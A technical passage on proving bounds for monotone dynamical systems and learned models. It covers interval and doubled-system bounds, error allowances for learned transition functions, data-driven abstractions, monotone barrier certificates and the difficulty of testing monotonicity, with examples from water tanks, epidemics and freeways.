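In the wider box, the drain is closed at the lower corner, so the split gives the same bound as if the tank had no switch. In the narrower box, the drain is open at both corners and the split's bound is exact. The true state satisfies both bounds, so a program can compute both at every step and keep the tighter one. But for a trained network, the envelope usually needs a solver, while the split needs two evaluations.

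### How the excess grows

A bound that is exact for one step can become useless after ten. Suppose a two-variable system rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step. If the starting states fill an upright square, the smallest upright box around the states after one step is 27% wider than that square. The next bound is computed from the whole box, including corners that no run reaches. After ten steps, the real states fill a square about a third as wide as the original, but the bound is 11 times as wide as the original. Each step increases the bound's width relative to the real square's by a factor of √2.

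For linear systems, Coogan's decomposition function applies the positive coefficients to the values at one corner of the box and the negative coefficients to the values at the other. The widths of the box therefore evolve as if every coefficient were positive. If effects would still die out with all the signs made positive, the width of the bound dies out too. The two tanks meet this condition even when the operator cuts the pump by 0.4 cm for each extra centimetre in tank 2, which makes one coefficient −0.1. In the long run, the box then shrinks by about a third each minute. Weak negative feedback therefore does no harm here, but strong rotation can stop the box from shrinking.

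The epidemic model is an unfavorable case. With 90% of people susceptible and 2% to 10% infectious, the doubled system gives these upper bounds on the infectious share.

| Day | True worst case | Doubled system | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 23% | 35% | 38% |
| 9 | 14% | 97% | over 100% |

The doubled system is better than the envelope because its susceptible share does fall. But the share falls only as fast as in the mildest epidemic, so the upper bound combines a large pool of susceptible people with the infections of the most severe epidemic. No real epidemic has both, because severe ones use up susceptible people quickly.

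*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) reduces the excess by changing coordinates before building the doubled system. Suppose, for example, that both variables become x₁ − x₂ at each step. A box that starts as a square doubles in width at every step, although every state reaches zero after two steps. In the coordinates x₁ − x₂ and x₂, the system is monotone, and the box also shrinks to zero after two steps. In the rotation example, however, no linear change of coordinates stops the box from growing.

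Coogan and Arcak divide the state space into many small boxes instead of following one growing box. For each small box, they compute the two-corner bound once and record which other boxes it overlaps. This gives a finite map of possible moves, which a program can search for a path from the starting boxes to a dangerous one. The system is safe if no such path exists. Any path found may be a false alarm, because the map can join moves that no single run makes in sequence. They used such maps to analyse an insect population and to choose settings for traffic signals. The number of boxes limits the method, since dividing each of 20 variables into ten intervals would produce 10²⁰ boxes.

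## What a certificate about the model proves about the real system

A solver can prove that a network's outputs never fall when its inputs rise, but the proof covers only the network. Applying the network's bound on flooding to the real tanks requires a further assumption, such as that the model is accurate to within a known error or that the tanks themselves preserve order.

### Four premises

Let f be the learned transition function and F the real one. The argument that relies on an accurate model has four premises:

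- The harm function h is monotone.
- The learned transition function f is monotone.
- At every state in the domain, each coordinate of f is within ε of the same coordinate of F.
- The real system stays in the domain, and so does the model's upper run.

Suppose the sensor box from a to b contains the true starting state. The upper run starts at b and adds ε to every coordinate after each step:

b₀ = b, bₖ₊₁ = f(bₖ) + ε.

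If the true state x is at or below bₖ after k steps, then

F(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ f(bₖ) + ε = bₖ₊₁.

The first inequality holds because the model is accurate, and the second because f is monotone. By induction, the true state never rises above the upper run. Since h is monotone, h(bₖ) bounds the real harm after k steps.

The real system F need not be monotone, because the proof never compares F at two different states. For example, let F(x) be 0.9x up to x = 0.5 and 0.9x − 0.01 above that. F reverses the order of two states just below and just above 0.5, but the model f(x) = 0.9x is monotone and within 0.01 of F everywhere, so the bound holds with ε = 0.01. Large order violations in F loosen the bound, because ε must be at least half the largest violation.

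The proof also needs less accuracy than the third premise requires. It still holds if f is too high, so an upper envelope needs no allowance. Error matters only at states the real system visits. If the two tanks never hold more than 80 cm in total, the model can be badly wrong at the corner (60, 30), as long as it is monotone.

### How the allowance grows

In a system with one state variable, let s be the largest slope of f. After k steps, the allowances have raised the upper run by at most

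ε(1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹).

The table gives this total for ε = 0.01.

| Largest slope | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With a slope of 0.9, the total allowance never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. With a slope of 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps, more than a thousand times ε. A system that always has this slope also multiplies any difference between two starting states by 117 over those 50 steps, so even a perfect model would give a loose bound if the sensor were imprecise. Measuring more often helps with both problems. If a sensor report arrives every ten steps, the allowance at a slope of 1.1 never exceeds 0.16.

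The two tanks are a mild case, because drainage limits the total error to 5ε. With ε = 1 cm, the bound on harm after one minute rises from 3 to 4, after two minutes from 4.2 to 6, and after three minutes from 4.92 to 7.36. The long-run limit rises from 7.5 to 12.5.

### Objections to the premises

A harm function covers only the harms its designers thought of, and some of those may not be monotone. If a harm falls and then rises, recoding the state or checking both ends of the range can help. An omitted harm is a worse problem, but any method of bounding harm would miss it, so it isn't a reason to prefer a different method. If h is a learned estimate that is never more than δ too low, adding δ to the final bound accounts for the error.

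The monotonicity of f is the easiest premise to support, because we can inspect the whole network. The proof depends on software, and most of the verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one faulty answer, but for a network with non-negative weights, a short program can check the signs of the saved weights. Tiny violations caused by rounding can be included in ε.

Accuracy is harder to defend because the real system can change after the modeller has measured ε. If limescale halves the flow through the outlet of tank 1, a tank that starts the minute at 60 cm ends it 6 cm higher than the model predicts, so an ε of 1 cm no longer holds. A monitor can compare each measurement with the last prediction and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds ε. It detects the change only after the first bad prediction, so the operator needs to keep the level far enough below the safety line that one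 such error won't take the water over it.

The premise about the domain looks circular. The error bound holds only inside the domain, yet we need it to show that the system stays there. Induction removes the circle if the domain, with corners l and u, passes the two-corner test with a margin of ε:

f(l) ≥ l + ε and f(u) ≤ u − ε.

If the state x is in the domain now, the error bound applies now, so F(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ f(u) + ε ≤ u. The lower corner works the same way, so the next state is in the domain too. The fourth premise therefore follows from the second and third, plus two evaluations of f. With both tanks 100 cm tall, the domain only just passed the original test, which leaves no room for any error in tank 1. If the domain limits tank 2 to 70 cm, the upper corner (100, 70) moves to (91, 65), and the test tolerates an ε of up to 5 cm. (The lower corner needs no margin, because a water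 level can't be negative.)

When the controller is learned, a program can also check the domain during operation. *Deterministic safety guarantees for learning-based control of monotone nonlinear systems under uncertainty* proposes simulating one step ahead before each action. If the action would take the system outside a set where some allowed action can always keep it, a fallback controller takes over.

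### Where the error bound can come from

Test records alone cannot determine ε, because the real system can differ from the model by any amount between the tested states. Suppose a relief valve in tank 1 sticks only when the level is between 55.00 and 55.01 cm. If an engineer tests the model at 10,000 random levels between 0 and 100 cm, there is a 37% chance that none of them falls in that range.

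The records can support a probabilistic claim. If 30,000 independent tests find no error above ε, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 states of that kind have a larger error. Over 50 steps, the chance of meeting such a state is then at most 0.5%, provided that the states at each step resemble the tested ones, which they probably don't in an emergency.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function can change, so engineers can use it to bound a model's error at states between the ones they test. Suppose that changing each water level by at most some distance changes the next levels by at most the same distance, both in the real tanks and in the model. The gap between the tanks and the model then changes by at most twice that distance. If the engineer tests every combination of whole-centimetre levels, each state is within half a centimetre of a tested one in both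 levels, so its error is at most 1 cm more than the largest measured error.

Two tanks require 101² = 10,201 tests, and 20 tanks require about 10⁴⁰ unless each tank depends on only a few others. In a row of tanks where each tank's next level depends on at most three current levels, about a million tests per tank are enough. The Lipschitz bound has to come from physics, because an estimate from data could miss a float switch, which can cause a sudden jump that would violate any such bound.

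The problem is easier when the network is a fast substitute for a known simulator, because a verifier can work from the code of both. It divides the domain into small boxes, computes a range for each function on each box, and uses the two ranges to bound the difference between the functions. For simple models, a formula gives the bound directly. If a one-variable model draws straight lines between exact values of F at points spaced s apart, its error is at most Ms²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of F's second derivative. For the population model F(x) = 3x(1 − x), M is 6, so a spacing of 0.1 gives ε = 0.0075. The straight-line model is also monotone between 0 and 0.5.

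These methods bound the distance from the network to the simulator. If the network is within 0.5 cm of the simulator and the simulator is within 2 cm of the tanks, ε is 2.5 cm. The 2 cm bound still needs evidence from the tanks.

### Assuming that the real system preserves order

The other route assumes that the real system is monotone and makes no claim about a model's accuracy. Under that assumption, a finite number of measurements bounds the system's next state from every state between them. *Data-Driven Abstraction of Monotone Systems* (Makdesi, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) uses observed transitions to bound an unknown monotone system. A transition recorded from a state at or above x gives an upper limit on the next state from x, and one recorded from a state at or below x gives a lower limit.

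Suppose an engineer has three records from the tanks, all with the pump at 20 cm a minute.

| Start | One minute later |
|---|---|
| (55, 25) | (55, 29) |
| (65, 35) | (63, 37) |
| (70, 30) | (64, 36) |

The upper corner of the sensor report, (60, 30), lies below the starts of the last two records, so the next state is at most 63 cm in tank 1 and 36 cm in tank 2. The first record shows that the next state is at least (55, 29). The harm after one minute is therefore at most 6, while the exact tank law gives 3. Bounding the harm in the second minute requires more data, because no existing record starts at or above (63, 36). Adding a record from (70, 40) to (67, 41) gives a bound of 11 for that minute, while the true value is 4.2.

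*Data-Driven Models of Monotone Systems* proves that no method can get tighter bounds than these from the data without further assumptions, because any bounds that hold for every monotone function consistent with the data must contain them. *Efficient Data-Driven Abstraction of Monotone Systems with Disturbances* computes bounds on a fixed partition of the states in time proportional to the number of samples.

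Upper and lower limits can also settle whether a safe controller exists. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) build a pessimistic model from the upper limits and an optimistic one from the lower limits. Suppose the goal is to keep every level below a threshold. If a controller achieves this in the pessimistic model, a version of it works on the real system. If no controller achieves it in the optimistic model, none exists for the real system either. If neither is the case, the data don't settle the question. The data must come from runs with the disturbance at its maximum, or the engineer must know how strongly disturbances affect the next state and widen the limits accordingly.

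Saoud and colleagues need a bound on the derivatives only to guarantee that the limits are tight. If there is a record slightly above every grid point, for every input, the derivative bound caps how far the data can overstate the next state. A mistake in that bound would make the limits looser than promised but still valid. In the approach that uses an accurate model, the same mistake could make the safety bound false.

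The two routes also combine. If F and f are both monotone, then for any state x in a grid cell with lower corner p and upper corner q,

F(x) − f(x) ≤ F(q) − f(p).

Measurements at the grid points therefore limit how far the model can underpredict, without requiring a Lipschitz bound. For a model that matches the tank law exactly, a 1 cm grid gives an allowance of 0.8 cm. But the number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of variables. With many variables, few random records start above or below any given state, so the engineer has to choose where to measure.

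### Monotone barrier certificates

Alavi and colleagues choose their measurements well enough to handle thousands of variables. Their method uses a barrier certificate, a monotone function B that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) had shown that finding such a B proves a monotone system safe. Alavi and colleagues prove that, conversely, every safe monotone system with an upper-closed danger zone has such a B.

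The proof constructs B from the set of all states that the system can reach and all states below them. B is low on this set and high elsewhere. It is monotone because the set contains everything below its members. The set contains no unsafe state, since any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe. No step leaves the set, because if x ≤ y and the system can reach y, it can also reach F(y), and F(x) ≤ F(y). So a search restricted to monotone functions still includes a valid B for every safe system, though training may fail to find it.

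Alavi and colleagues search with Max-Monotone Networks, which have the form

B(x) = minⱼ Nⱼ(gⱼ(x)).

Here g₀ is the largest coordinate of x, and each other gⱼ is the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights. Each Nⱼ is a small, single-input monotone network. This form can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit box. It also suits the test problems, in which a state is unsafe when any variable exceeds a limit, so the largest coordinate alone determines whether a state is unsafe. On the 1,000-variable freeway and a 2,000-variable population model, neither a network with non-negative weights nor Sill's min-max network produced a certificate within 12 hours. The Max-Monotone Network took nine minutes on the freeway and one minute on the population model.

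Checking several steps ahead reduces the number of boxes needed. For a freeway with two sections, the one-step check failed with four boxes. One box covered all densities from 0 to 40, and one step from its upper corner, (40, 40), takes the first section above 40. Dividing the states more finely worked, but it took 103,000 boxes. Checking 100 steps ahead, by which time the congestion has cleared, succeeded with the original four boxes in 0.05 seconds. This version also requires B to stay low for the first 100 steps from the highest starting state.

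The table compares the method with two others on population models of increasing size. One searches for a certificate and corrects it with counterexamples, and the other relies on a Lipschitz bound.

| Variables | Counterexamples | Lipschitz bound | Alavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 s, 1,000 samples | 86 s, 1,000,000 samples | 5 s, 9 samples |
| 3 | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours | 6 s, 10 samples |
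| 10 | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours | 6 s, 17 samples |
| 100 | no result in 12 hours | out of memory | 10 s, 107 samples |

Both rival methods also failed on every larger system, including the power grid with 13,659 variables. Neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures how much that assumption helps. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes does not grow too. The two-section freeway shows that sometimes it must. The power-grid result proves only that a particular controller keeps the simulated angles below 22.5 degrees when they start below 11.25 degrees. It does not cover every possible disturbance.

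All these proofs assume monotonicity, and the samples do not establish it. Measuring the effect of each variable at a single state of the power grid would take 13,660 queries, one at the state itself and one with each variable raised. The whole proof used 13,666 queries, only six more. If the assumption is false, the proof can fail without warning, as the corner argument did for the tanks with the float switch.

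### What data can show about monotonicity

One pair of runs can refute monotonicity. If tank 2 ends up lower when the tanks start at (60, 30) than when they start at (54, 30), with the same pump rate, the tanks do not preserve order. The difference must be larger than measurement error could produce, so if readings are accurate to 0.2 cm, an apparent reversal of 0.4 cm is not enough.

No finite number of runs can prove monotonicity, because a reversal may lie between the inputs tested. A statistical test can support monotonicity only by failing to find a reversal, which is weak evidence if the test rarely detects real ones. *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) reports simulations with 50 observations of a function of one variable. For one family of mostly rising curves, the test detected a shallow dip at most 1% of the time, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate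 it allows. It detected a deeper dip at least 95% of the time.

Monotonicity is harder to test with several variables, because two observations that differ in one variable usually differ in the others too, which can look like a reversal. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) has to assume bounded slopes to keep the resulting bias small. *Posterior Contraction and Testing for Multivariate Isotonic Regression* (2022) reports that no test of monotonicity in several variables seemed to exist. It proposes one and measures its power on functions of two variables, far fewer variables than most world models have.

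Black (2023), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions*, shows that high dimension is a fundamental obstacle to testing monotonicity from random samples. Suppose a function with d on-off inputs and an on-off output is either monotone or would need at least a share q of its values changed to become monotone. Telling these cases apart takes a number of samples exponential in √d/q or d, whichever is smaller. A test that never rejects a monotone function has to find a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. One method, from 2000, needs on the order of √(2ᵈ/q) samples, or about 10¹⁶ for 100 inputs and q = 1%.

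Testing is difficult because random states are rarely comparable. Black's proof uses functions whose inputs fall into a huge number of groups, and no input in one group is above or below an input in another. Within each group, the output is either constant or random. A tester can't tell which until two samples land in the same group, and with N groups that takes about √N samples.

Choosing the states makes testing much cheaper, which is possible with a simulator and sometimes with a laboratory rig. *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L^1 Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions* (2023) uses queries that measure the effect of one variable at a time, and the number it needs grows in proportion to the number of variables. Ferreira Pinto (2024), in *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing*, reduces this by picking a random state, raising a random selection of the variables slightly,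 and checking whether the output falls. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the test needs

√d × M²/r²

queries, where M is the function's Lipschitz constant and r is the smallest distance from monotonicity that the test has to detect. With 100 variables, M = 1 and r = 0.1, that is 1,000. The test never rejects a monotone function, and it rejects one at least r away with a probability of at least two thirds.

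However, r is a root-mean-square distance over the whole domain, while a safety bound depends on the worst case. Suppose a function of ten variables has a reversal of size 1, confined to a tenth of each variable's range. Its distance from monotonicity is at most 0.000005, and for that distance the formula gives more than a trillion queries. Passing the test with fewer queries would not rule out a reversal that makes the safety bound false.

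Engineers therefore usually argue that a system is monotone from its mechanism. Jafarpour and colleagues justify assuming monotonicity by prior knowledge of physical properties, as in traffic networks and power systems. Knowing the mechanism also helps engineers find violations. A random test would seldom start two runs just either side of 55 cm, but an engineer who knows the tank has a float switch would try that pair first.
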